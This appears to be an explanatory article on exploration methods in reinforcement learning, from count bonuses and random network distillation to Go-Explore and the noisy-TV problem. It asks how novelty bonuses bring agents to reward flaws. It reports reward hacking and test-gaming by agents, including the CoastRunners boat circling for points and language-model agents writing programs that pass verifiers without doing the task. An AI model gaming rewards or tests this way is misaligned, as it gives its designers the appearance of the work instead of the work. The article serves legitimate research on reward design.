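# Novelty-Seeking Agents and Reward Flaws in Unvisited States

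## Rewards, visited states and flaws that training never reaches

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. When people design the rewards, it is easy to make a slight mistake and reward something nobody wanted. Such a mistake can affect what the program learns only if the program encounters it during training. Exploration methods, which determine what the program tries next, can therefore affect whether it learns from these mistakes, as well as how fast it learns. Some of these methods give the program extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, where undiscovered mistakes in the reward lie.

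### Agents, policies and rewards

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard setting as a loop between an agent (the program that learns) and an environment (everything the program acts on). At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights, written θ.

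An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of its states, actions and rewards. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting a little less. The extrinsic reward is the one the designer supplies for the task, such as the score in a game. The term distinguishes it from a second reward that some learning systems compute themselves.

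### Why an unvisited state teaches nothing

Policy-gradient methods change θ in whichever direction raises the expected return. That return is an average over every trajectory the policy might produce, far too many to list. The usual derivation gets round this with an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. With that substitution, the gradient of the average becomes an average of gradients, and a program can estimate it by running the policy and seeing what happens. The environment's own probabilities drop out along the way, because they do not depend on θ. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, the estimate is

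$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\; A(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})$$

Here N is the number of sampled trajectories, T is their length, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The gradient of the log-probability is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely in that state. The advantage, A, is the expected return from the action minus the policy's average return from the same state. The update makes an action more likely if it does better than that average and less likely if it does worse. Reward affects the update only through A, which multiplies the gradients for actions the agent actually took.

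This sum has terms only for states that appeared in at least one of the N trajectories. Suppose a maze has a side room where a coding error gives the agent 1,000 points per step. If the agent completes a million episodes without entering the room, those points never appear in any return, and the updates are the same as they would have been if the room gave zero points or minus 1,000.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) also writes the same gradient as a sum over all states, each weighted by how often the current policy visits it. A state that the policy cannot reach has weight zero. A state that it reaches once in a million episodes has a tiny positive weight in the exact gradient, but training works from samples, and a run of ten thousand episodes has only about a one per cent chance of including that state. Whether training visits such a state is therefore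 partly a matter of luck. A single visit to the side room can also change training abruptly, since it would produce an enormous advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, limits the incentive to move the policy far in one update, which slows the effect of such a visit without removing it.

Language models can learn from the same kind of update. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, in this setting. A strange answer that would fool the grader does not directly affect the model until the model produces it.

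The drawback of this protection is that good states the agent never visits don't affect the update either. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent that sees only a small part of its environment makes worse decisions. Nobody designs a narrow search as a safety measure, and most research on exploration aims to widen the search.

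### What generalisation changes

A neural network policy uses the same weights for every state, so an update that makes the agent turn left in one corridor may also make it turn left in a corridor it has never entered. If the policy were a table with a separate row for each state, an update would leave the rows of unvisited states unchanged.

The spillover is larger than most practitioners expected. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured it in Atari agents that learn to estimate the return from each action and prefer the action with the highest estimate. In one agent, a single update on 32 recorded steps changed the preferred action in about 9 per cent of states. In a second agent, with a different design and much larger batches, the figure was about 6 per cent. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take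 to change the preferred action in a tenth of all states, and the median guess was 1,000. Most of the effect disappeared when they replaced the deep network with a linear one.

The test states came from the agent's stored experience, so the experiment shows changes outside the current batch but does not directly show changes in states the agent has never seen. The spillover probably reaches some of those states too, but this is an inference. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyses the same phenomenon formally and adds that unintended changes in the value estimates and in the policy feed into each other as training goes on.

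Such a change does not depend on the reward in the unvisited state. Generalisation might turn the maze agent toward the side room or away from it, and the 1,000 points would not affect which. Once the agent is inside, the ordinary update takes over. Schaul and colleagues also found that churn is a source of exploration, so an agent can reach new states without being told to explore. In many games, their agents still learned well after the researchers turned off random actions early in training, but performance often collapsed when the researchers also kept churn out of the agents' behaviour.

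### Flaws, bugs and exploits

Writers on this subject often use "reward hacking" for several different things, including reward flaws, environment bugs and exploits. A reward flaw is a state or behaviour that earns extrinsic reward although the designer would not want it. An environment bug is a fault in the simulator, emulator or game, such as a wall that a character can walk through. It is a reward flaw only if it also earns extrinsic reward. An exploit is a behaviour that an agent has learned and that collects reward from a reward flaw. The flaw itself exists from the day the designer finishes the task, whether or not any agent learns to exploit it.

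Many reward flaws involve no software bug. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a small extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar distinction between faulty reward signals and environments with loopholes. The usual remedy is to change what earns reward in the first case and to repair the environment in the second. The paper concedes that the boundary is fuzzy, because reward and environment define the task together.

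Other bugs bring no reward, or bring it only to some agents. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in games and let AI models play them. Models that read a planted solution file consistently won more often. Planted faults in the game logic gave mixed results, and some models triggered a fault without working out how to use it to win. So the same bug can be useless to one agent and useful to a more capable one.

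Reward flaws remain common in current training tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested 1,860 tasks for language-model agents, each with a verifier, a program that checks the output and issues the reward. The researchers told several models to look for ways to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second, more intensive round on 395 suspect tasks, they confirmed that 331 tasks, about 18 per cent of the total, were hackable. The most frequent trick was to write a program that passed the tests without doing the work. Because the models were told to search for flaws, this figure measures the share of tasks with a flaw that a determined search can find. Ordinary training could find those flaws much less often.

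### A flaw that training did reach

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players normally try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would track the informal goal of finishing the race.

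The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to coincide with their reappearance. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. Its average score was still 20 per cent above that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way. In the terms above, the lagoon loop was a reward flaw, and the circling was the exploit. There is no sign of an environment bug, since the targets reappeared as designed. A designer could have removed the flaw by rewarding progress or by moving the targets, which illustrates how unclear the boundary between reward and environment can be.

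The post doesn't name the learning algorithm or the exploration method, and it mentions no extra reward for novelty. The agent plausibly found the exploit through small improvements that each earned slightly more points, because the exploit consists of hitting targets, which also earned points everywhere else.

A much simpler racing task shows the same pattern with a known algorithm. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a "boat race" on a five-by-five grid, taken from a 2017 collection of safety test environments. Four arrow tiles mark the clockwise direction around a wall. An agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow. It can step on and off one tile from the correct side and collect the 3 points on every second move without going around the wall. The researchers wanted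 ten well-behaved policies as a starting point for other experiments. They had to train them with PPO on a separate, hidden measure of true performance, because an agent that trains on the visible reward finds the exploit by itself.

Neither flaw is far out of the way. In the gridworld, the flaw is on the track, and an agent that moves about at all will soon step back onto a tile it has just left. The maze is different because the agent gets no reward on the way to the side room. Whether an agent finds a flaw like this depends on how it explores.

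### Undirected and directed exploration

Amin and colleagues credit one of the first general classifications of exploration methods to Thrun's *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning* (1992), which distinguishes undirected from directed exploration. An undirected agent explores through random noise, regardless of what it has seen before, while a directed agent seeks out states because they are unfamiliar or uncertain.

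The simplest undirected method is epsilon-greedy. The agent takes the action it currently rates best with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. With two actions and ε at 0.1, it takes the higher-rated action 95 per cent of the time, whether the estimated values are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. Boltzmann exploration makes each action's probability depend on the estimated values. In Murphy's worked example, the higher-rated action gets nearly all the probability in the first case and 55 per cent in the second. Where actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a common choice is action noise, a small random disturbance added to the policy's output. Many policy-gradient systems also include an entropy term in the training objective, which favours policies that spread their probability over several actions and keeps the agent from settling on one too early.

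None of these methods records where the agent has been, so the agent is as likely to try a random action in a room it has entered ten thousand times as in one it has just discovered. Undirected exploration often reaches new states, but only as a by-product.

Directed methods do use such a record. Thrun and Moller, in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, list the options in use by the early 1990s: prefer states the agent has rarely visited, states it has not visited recently, or states where its predictions have been poor. They tested a version of the last idea on a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle by either of two equally good paths. With random exploration, the robot crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs and found neither path. An agent that mostly exploited what it already knew crashed 11,000 times in 15,000 runs and found one path. The directed explorer crashed 4,000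 times in 15,000 runs and found both.

The robot's method balanced curiosity against expected cost and switched exploration off when it predicted a collision. That works for hazards that the objective penalizes. A flawed reward function can instead reward bad states, and an agent that weighs curiosity against expected reward has no reason to avoid them. The low crash count is therefore not evidence that directed exploration is safe in general.

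Modern directed methods often work by changing the reward. The learning system computes a novelty bonus, also called intrinsic reward, that is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar, and adds it to the extrinsic reward. The policy update stays the same but uses this sum instead of the extrinsic reward alone. In the maze, the agent now receives a bonus for its first step into the side room, even before the coding error gives it any reward, and it may also receive one for entering the unexplored passage that leads there. The bonus is meant to increase coverage, the share of reachable states that the agent has visited, and it tends to do so. It can therefore also lead the agent to reward flaws that would be harmless if the agent never visited them.

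## How count bonuses, random network distillation and Go-Explore work

Novelty bonuses began with counting visits, and most later methods try to get the effect of a count in environments where counting is impractical.

### Counting visits

The learning system keeps a tally of how often the agent has visited each state and computes the bonus from it:

$$r_{\text{total}}(s) = r_{\text{extrinsic}}(s) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

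Here n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, and the designer picks β to set the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 at the first visit, 0.1 at the 100th and 0.01 at the 10,000th.

The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. An agent therefore needs four times as many visits to halve its uncertainty about a state. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) notes that most theoretical results on exploration rest on 1/√n. It also cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus falling as fast as 1/n cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little. Over 10,000 visits to one state, a bonus of 1/√n adds up to about 199, and a bonus of 1/n to about 10.

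In the maze with the faulty side room, the bonus matters mainly in the passage to that room, where the agent earns no other reward. The bonus fades over time, but the room's 1,000 points per step do not, so the bonus can permanently affect what the agent learns.

The agent receives a count bonus only after arriving in a state, so the bonus cannot attract it to a state it has not yet reached. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) say in *#Exploration* that their count-based method still needs uninformed exploration at the start for this reason. The agent first reaches new states largely by luck. The bonus then brings it back to the edge of what it has seen, so that the next lucky step starts from there. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows in a controlled test that existing methods still lack optimism about states the agent has never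 visited, and proposes a bonus that supplies it.

### Pseudo-counts

Exact counts work when an environment has few states, such as the squares of a small grid. In an Atari game, the state is usually a picture of 210 by 160 pixels, and it becomes a different state whenever an enemy moves or a digit in the score changes. Bellemare and colleagues point out that almost every such state has a count of zero. Every frame then looks equally new, so the bonus doesn't guide the agent.

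They replaced the tally with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each picture on the basis of the pictures it has already processed. Let ρ be the probability of the current frame before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. A model that simply counted, with N visits to this frame among n frames in all, would give

$$\rho = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

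The method runs this backwards. It takes ρ and ρ′ from the model, treats N and n as unknowns, and solves for N. The solution is the pseudo-count:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose the model assigns a frame a probability ρ of 0.02. If training on the frame once more raises the probability to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2. If the probability rises only to 0.021, the pseudo-count is about 20, because a frame that barely changes the model must resemble many earlier ones. A frame can therefore have a high pseudo-count even if that exact frame has never occurred before, when its raw count would be zero.

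Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their test agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking upwards for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and rose with later ones, although the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between common and rare events was also wrong. These errors are acceptable for a bonus because β can correct an error in scale, and the bonus mainly has to be larger for rarer states.

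*Montezuma's Revenge* was a harder test and became the standard benchmark for exploration. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and the player must collect keys to open doors. Even under perfect play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Most published agents before 2016 scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues gave their agent a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which peaks at 0.5 for a completely new frame. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to pass through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

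These experiments used a crude density model that worked pixel by pixel. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced it with a neural network and noted that hashing, a simpler technique, fits the same framework.

### Hashing and the choice of what counts as new

Hashing sorts similar pictures into groups and counts visits to each group. Tang and colleagues most often used SimHash, which multiplies the numbers describing a state by a fixed random matrix with k rows and keeps only the sign of each result, giving a code of k plus and minus signs. Similar states tend to get the same code and so share a counter. The bonus is still β/√n, where n is now the count for the code.

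Longer codes distinguish states more finely, but a code can be too short or too long. On the game *Frostbite*, the agent scored 3,326 with 16-bit codes, 4,683 with 256-bit codes and 1,117 with 512-bit codes. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 codes, too few to separate states that matter. At 512 bits, the codes picked up trivial details of the image, so every state seemed new and the bonus stopped being informative.

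A finer code can also make exploration worse if the added detail is irrelevant. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Tang and colleagues built a hash by hand from the agent's position, the room number and a few other items in the console's memory. An agent using it scored 5,661 on average, but the average dropped to 1,672 when they added the positions of the enemies. Each new arrangement of enemies had a new code, so the agent received a bonus for watching them move at a distance and spent less effort on entering other rooms. Replacing the enemy positions with random values lowered the average less, to 3,112.

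A novelty bonus leads to states that differ in whatever the code records. If the maze's side room shared a code with the main corridor, their shared count would already be in the thousands when the agent first entered the room, and the bonus would do almost nothing to bring the agent there. So a designer who chooses the code also chooses, probably without thinking about it, which kinds of reward flaw the search is likely to uncover.

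The size of the bonus also matters. Tang and colleagues varied β on *Frostbite* with 256-bit codes, giving the agent the contents of the console's memory instead of images. The agent scored 397 without a bonus, 7,849 at β = 0.2, and 374 at β = 1.6, where the bonus overwhelmed the game's own reward. With a bonus that large, an agent may visit many states without learning to collect much reward from them, whether or not the reward is flawed.

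A good bonus does not guarantee good exploration either. With images as input, the hashing agents never averaged more than 238 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 3,439 for pseudo-counts. Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to their learning algorithm, which discards its experience after each update and so makes little use of a rare reward. As evidence, they cite the pseudo-count bonus, which earned only 142 points when Bellemare and colleagues combined it with another algorithm that discards its experience.

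### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way to measure familiarity without a density model or a code. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks in addition to the agent's policy. The first, the target network, starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers, f(x). These numbers mean nothing in particular, but the same screen always produces the same list. The second network, the predictor, trains on the screens that the agent visits and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the squared error:

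$$i(x) = \lVert \hat{f}(x;\theta) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

In this formula θ stands for the predictor's weights, not the policy's. After many visits to a room, the predictor copies the target well on screens from that room, so the bonus there is small. The predictor hasn't been trained on unfamiliar screens, so its error on them is large. Earlier bonuses of this kind rewarded errors in predicting the next screen, which can stay large even in familiar places when the environment is random. RND's target is a fixed function of the current screen, so it contains no randomness to predict.

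Ordinary training evidently does not teach the predictor to copy the target perfectly on inputs it has never processed, at least for pictures of handwritten digits. If a powerful enough predictor did learn to do this, the bonus for new screens would vanish. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested for such copying by training a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and measuring its error on new examples of that digit. The error fell steadily as the number of training examples of that digit grew.

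The RND bonus is harder to interpret than a count. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls RND the most popular exploration algorithm but notes that no one can predict how fast the bonus falls with repeated visits, because that depends on how the network learns. Burda and colleagues handle the bonus's unpredictable scale by dividing it by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary.

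### Two kinds of return

In ordinary training, the return stops at "game over" because no more points can follow. Burda and colleagues let the intrinsic return, which comes from the bonus, continue into the next game. They give the example of a player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room, knowing she will probably lose the game. If her return ended there, she would be too cautious to try, even though losing only means the boredom of replaying the opening.

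"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" keeps the usual cut-off at game over for the extrinsic reward to avoid a reward flaw. If this reward carried over into the next game, as the novelty bonus does, an agent could find a reward near the start, lose on purpose and collect the same reward again, forever.

The value network predicts the return from each state, which supplies the baseline for the advantage. It has two outputs, or heads, one for the extrinsic return and one for the intrinsic return, and training uses their sum as the value. The heads can use different discount factors. In the main experiments these were 0.999 for the extrinsic return and 0.99 for the intrinsic return, so a reward 100 steps away kept about 90 per cent of its weight if it came from the score and about 37 per cent if it came from the bonus. Two heads are useful because they let the two returns follow different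 rules. They brought no advantage when both returns stopped at game over.

Under this design, the agent loses no novelty reward when it loses a life. The researchers noticed that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and slipped between laser gates. They suggest that such states stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to survive, which keeps the bonus high. This matters for reward flaws because an agent like this will try risky and contrived situations that a score-driven player would avoid, and designers have probably tested those situations least.

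### What RND achieved in 2018

In one experiment, agents trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* with only the novelty bonus and no information about points or room numbers. They consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and one run found 21. Their scores also rose, because picking up keys and opening doors earned points as well as leading to new rooms. Four out of five runs in the best setting reached 6,700 points at their peak.

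These agents did not keep repeating the behaviour that scored, because repeated interactions stop being novel. An agent trained only on novelty may therefore find a reward flaw and then move on. It learns to exploit the flaw only if it is also trained on the extrinsic reward, and nearly all practical systems combine the two rewards.

With the score restored, Burda and colleagues compared RND with plain PPO on six games in which rewards are rare. These are mean scores at the end of training, after about two billion frames:

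| Game | RND | Plain PPO | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |

The benefit is large in three games and small or absent in the others. In *Pitfall!*, neither agent found any positive reward. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) reports that on Atari games where exploration is easy, RND only matched random exploration, and pseudo-counts did worse on every game but one. A novelty bonus is therefore useful mainly where random actions rarely lead to a reward, as is the case for a reward flaw in a hard-to-reach state.

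Plain PPO, which explores without direction, scored 2,497 points and got past the first room, but it stalled well short of where RND did. Burda and colleagues report that an agent acting at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million. Training runs are long enough for both to happen repeatedly.

An agent trained with RND rarely saved the keys it needed for the two final doors of the first level. The level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. The exploration bonus was too small to encourage this, and the agent did it only by chance. The researchers concluded that RND handles short-term choices well, such as whether to touch an object, but cannot handle decisions that must be coordinated over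 long periods. The best single run visited all 24 rooms and passed the level once.

RND also computes its bonus only from the screens the agent receives. If a flaw depends on a hidden variable and the screen shows nothing unusual, the agent would get no extra bonus for reaching it. Agents could still reach it by chance or while looking for something else.

### Detachment and derailment

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), from Uber AI Labs, proposes two reasons why bonus-driven agents stall. Both concern getting back to places the agent has already found.

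Detachment means losing track of a promising area. For example, an agent might start each episode between a western and an eastern maze. It explores half of the western maze, using up the bonus along the way, then wanders by chance into the eastern maze, where the bonus is still plentiful, and explores all of it. The rest of the western maze is still new, but the route to it no longer earns a bonus and the network has probably lost the ability to follow it, so the agent has no incentive to go back. Letting the bonus grow back over time does not solve the problem, because the same sequence can repeat.

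Derailment means failing to get back to a place even though the bonus there is still high. Bonus-driven agents take some random actions to find new states, but these can also throw them off course on the way back. If a route takes 500 exact actions, each action has a 1 per cent chance of being random, and any random action spoils the attempt, the agent arrives less than once in 150 tries. Reducing the randomness makes the return reliable, but then the agent hardly explores once it gets there.

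Both explanations were hypotheses in 2019. The best evidence for derailment comes from *First return then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for success. A PPO agent with a count bonus trained for two billion frames and never earned the reward. In all 20 runs they analysed, the agent discovered how to touch the object and how to close both fingers on it. But in 18 of them, it had grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it had touched it. Grasping was among the rarest states and so carried one of the highest bonuses, which means the agent had an incentive to grasp again but could not do so reliably. Detachment has less direct support, and the two-maze story is a thought experiment.

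### The Go-Explore algorithm

Go-Explore separates returning to a place from exploring beyond it. The first phase trains no neural network. It builds an archive, starting with just the opening state of the game, by repeating the following steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive. A cell is a group of similar states. The 2019 version shrinks each frame to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness, and treats all frames with the same small picture as one cell. The choice is random but favours promising cells, such as those with few visits, and no cell ever has zero probability.
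2. Return to that cell without any exploratory noise. Since the game runs in an emulator, the program simply reloads the saved state.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time so that the character moves in a consistent direction.
4. Store every new cell along the way, with the route to it, the emulator's saved state, the score so far and the length of the route.
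5. If the agent reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score by a shorter route, replace the old entry.

Reloading a saved state always returns the agent to it, so derailment can't happen. The archive keeps every frontier, which prevents detachment. The agent then explores by taking random actions, and it still makes progress because each bout starts from a state that an earlier one reached.

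This phase produces a list of actions that works in a game with no randomness. A second phase uses a form of imitation training called the backward algorithm to turn this list into a policy that copes with random disturbances. The agent starts near the end of the recorded route and trains with PPO until it scores at least as well as the recording. The starting point then moves a little earlier, and the process repeats until the agent can play from the beginning. The agent does not have to copy the recorded actions, so it can drop detours and sometimes outscores the recording.

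Go-Explore can search widely without any reward, but when two routes lead to the same cell, step 5 keeps the one with the higher score. A route that gains points from a reward flaw therefore replaces a legitimate one, as happened with a bug in the treasure room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. At that stage, the route is only a stored sequence of actions. No policy has learned to use the flaw, and a person can delete the route before the second phase begins.

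Relying on saved states has another weakness, which the researchers call the busy-highway problem. Suppose a robot has to cross a motorway with a footbridge some distance away. If the traffic follows the same pattern every time, the search will eventually find a lucky dash between the cars. Because the dash is shorter, it replaces the route over the bridge, and the second phase then fails to turn it into a dependable policy. An exploit that depends on exact timing could fail for the same reason, so the archive may contain reward flaws that a trained agent could not use.

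### Results in 2019 and the Nature version

After 1.2 billion frames, the first phase had solved level 1 of *Montezuma's Revenge* in 57 of 100 runs, one of which also solved level 2. The runs visited 35 rooms on average. Successful runs took about 11 hours to solve level 1 on a single machine with 22 processor cores. Imitation training took about two and a half days. It worked in only 40 per cent of attempts with a single recorded route, but in all five attempts with ten routes from different runs. The resulting policies averaged 43,763 points, while the best bonus-driven agents until then had averaged around 11,500.

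That comparison somewhat favors Go-Explore. Its final policies faced the same kind of random disturbances at test time as the competing methods, but most of those methods also trained with randomness throughout and could not reload a saved state. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that developers who train in a simulator have no reason to give up the advantage. When they defined the cells by the character's position, room, level and keys, the average rose to 666,474. On *Pitfall!*, the search found 22 rooms and no reward when cells were based on shrunken pictures, because many different situations in that game look almost identical. With cells based on position and room number, it reached all 255 rooms. As with hashing, the results depended largely on which states the method treated as different.

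A revised version first appeared as the 2020 paper with the robot arm, and *Nature* published it in 2021. Among other changes, the program now adjusts the size and brightness levels of the shrunken picture as it runs instead of keeping them fixed. It also chooses cells using a simple weight, 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of exploration bouts that have visited the cell. A cell with 3 such visits is ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 399. This weight has nearly the same form as the count bonus, but it determines where the search starts rather than the agent's reward.

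The first phase of the revised version found routes with above-human scores in all 55 Atari games tested, including *Pitfall!* without position information. On the robot task, where the count bonus had failed, the full method succeeded in 99 per cent of runs.

The most important change for uses outside games is a variant that does not reload saved states. It trains a policy to travel to any chosen cell, following the best known route one cell at a time, and adds noise only when the policy fails to make progress. With position-based cells, it averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Exploring with this policy after arrival uncovered about four times as many new cells as random actions did. This variant no longer separates search from training, because the network learns during the search, partly from the game's own reward.

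### Where the methods stand now

These scores are now old, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the methods as baselines and components, and hard exploration remains difficult. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods based on intrinsic reward still fail to score at all on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and that RND needs about 50 million steps to make progress there. *TABX* (2026), a simulator for battles between teams of agents, uses RND as its representative exploration method, and *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies it to the internal activity of language models. The effect of newer bonuses can vary greatly by task. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), a bonus took agents from never solving one memory task to solving it reliably, but made no difference on another.

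*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) observes that practical systems still largely rely on small random changes to individual actions rather than directed exploration.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) combines ideas from RND and Go-Explore. Its method runs copies of a game in parallel, each taking 3 to 20 random actions at a time. It then picks the surviving copy with the highest score so far, using RND's prediction error to break ties. Copies that have died restart from that copy's position, and at intervals all the others do too. Imitation training follows the search, as in Go-Explore. On hard games, the search needed about a tenth as many interactions as standard bonus-driven agents.

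While no copy in the maze had scored, its rule for choosing the winner would break ties in favor of the copy in the least familiar position, so the group would spread into unexplored passages. Once a copy entered the side room and collected 1,000 points, it would become the winner, and the rest of the group would soon restart from inside the room.

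## The noisy-TV problem, a flaw in the bonus itself

A novelty bonus is also a reward, so an agent can collect it in ways its designer did not intend. In the best-known example, an agent that earns a bonus for being surprised finds a television showing random static. It stays there because it can never predict the next picture.

### Curiosity as prediction error

The thought experiment applies most directly to prediction-error curiosity, an older relative of random network distillation (RND). The learning system trains a forward model alongside the policy. At each step the model takes the current screen x and the agent's action a, and predicts the features φ of the next screen, a list of numbers that summarises it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the bonus as the model's surprise at what happened:

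$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

Here p is the probability the model gave to the features that then appeared. In practice they used the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. This error is large in places the agent has rarely visited and shrinks as the model trains on them.

This bonus can work well without any other reward. The researchers trained agents on it in 54 environments, with no score and no signal that a game had ended. Depending on the features used, the agents outscored random play in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games. One agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, and another, playing both sides of Pong, sustained rallies so long that they broke the emulator.

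The trouble starts when the next screen depends on chance. Suppose the forward model is perfect, so that it gives every possible outcome y its true probability. The average bonus is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x_t, a_t)\,\log p(y \mid x_t, a_t)$$

This quantity is the entropy of the transition, a standard measure of unpredictability that is zero if the outcome is certain. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin gives a bonus of 1 bit per toss, and a television that picks at random from 1,024 pictures gives 10 bits per picture. More training cannot reduce these bonuses, because the model is already perfect. The squared-error version has the same problem, but its bonus is the variance of the features instead of the entropy.

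An agent stops receiving a bonus for an ordinary corridor once its model has learned what the corridor looks like. A source of noise that gives a bonus of 1 per step yields 10,000 over 10,000 steps, and the same again over the next 10,000. More data removes the model's uncertainty about the corridor, which researchers call epistemic, but not its uncertainty about the noise, which they call aleatoric.

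Burda and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise in an environment that is not truly random if the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too simple or information is missing. For example, the order of a shuffled pack of cards is fixed, but the cards will still surprise an agent that cannot look through the pack.

Counting does not solve the problem either. If the system treats each picture of static as a separate state, every new picture has a count of zero. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a related result for an imaginary machine with an alarm that may never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between finding out whether the alarm will ever ring and keeping a display of partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it learns nothing by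 watching. Yet over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises their pseudo-count bonus chooses the display. So does every policy that maximises a discounted reward for surprise.

Better training would not fix this, because the display is the best choice under those bonuses. A bonus for information gain rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about how the world works. With that bonus, the agent chooses the question about the alarm instead, as long as it plans over a finite period or discounts later rewards.

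### The television in practice

Burda and colleagues did not notice the problem in their games, so they built the thought experiment in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned 1 point for reaching the goal. It typically learned to reach the goal every time when it had curiosity, but never found it without. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

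The television slowed learning drastically, but when the runs went on for long enough, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

A version of the noisy-TV problem arose in *Montezuma's Revenge*. While testing RND, Burda and colleagues also trained an agent on a forward-model bonus and kept everything else the same. The game used sticky actions, so the emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers add this randomness to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. By the end of training, the agent was going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, and the two rooms look different, so the prediction error stayed high.

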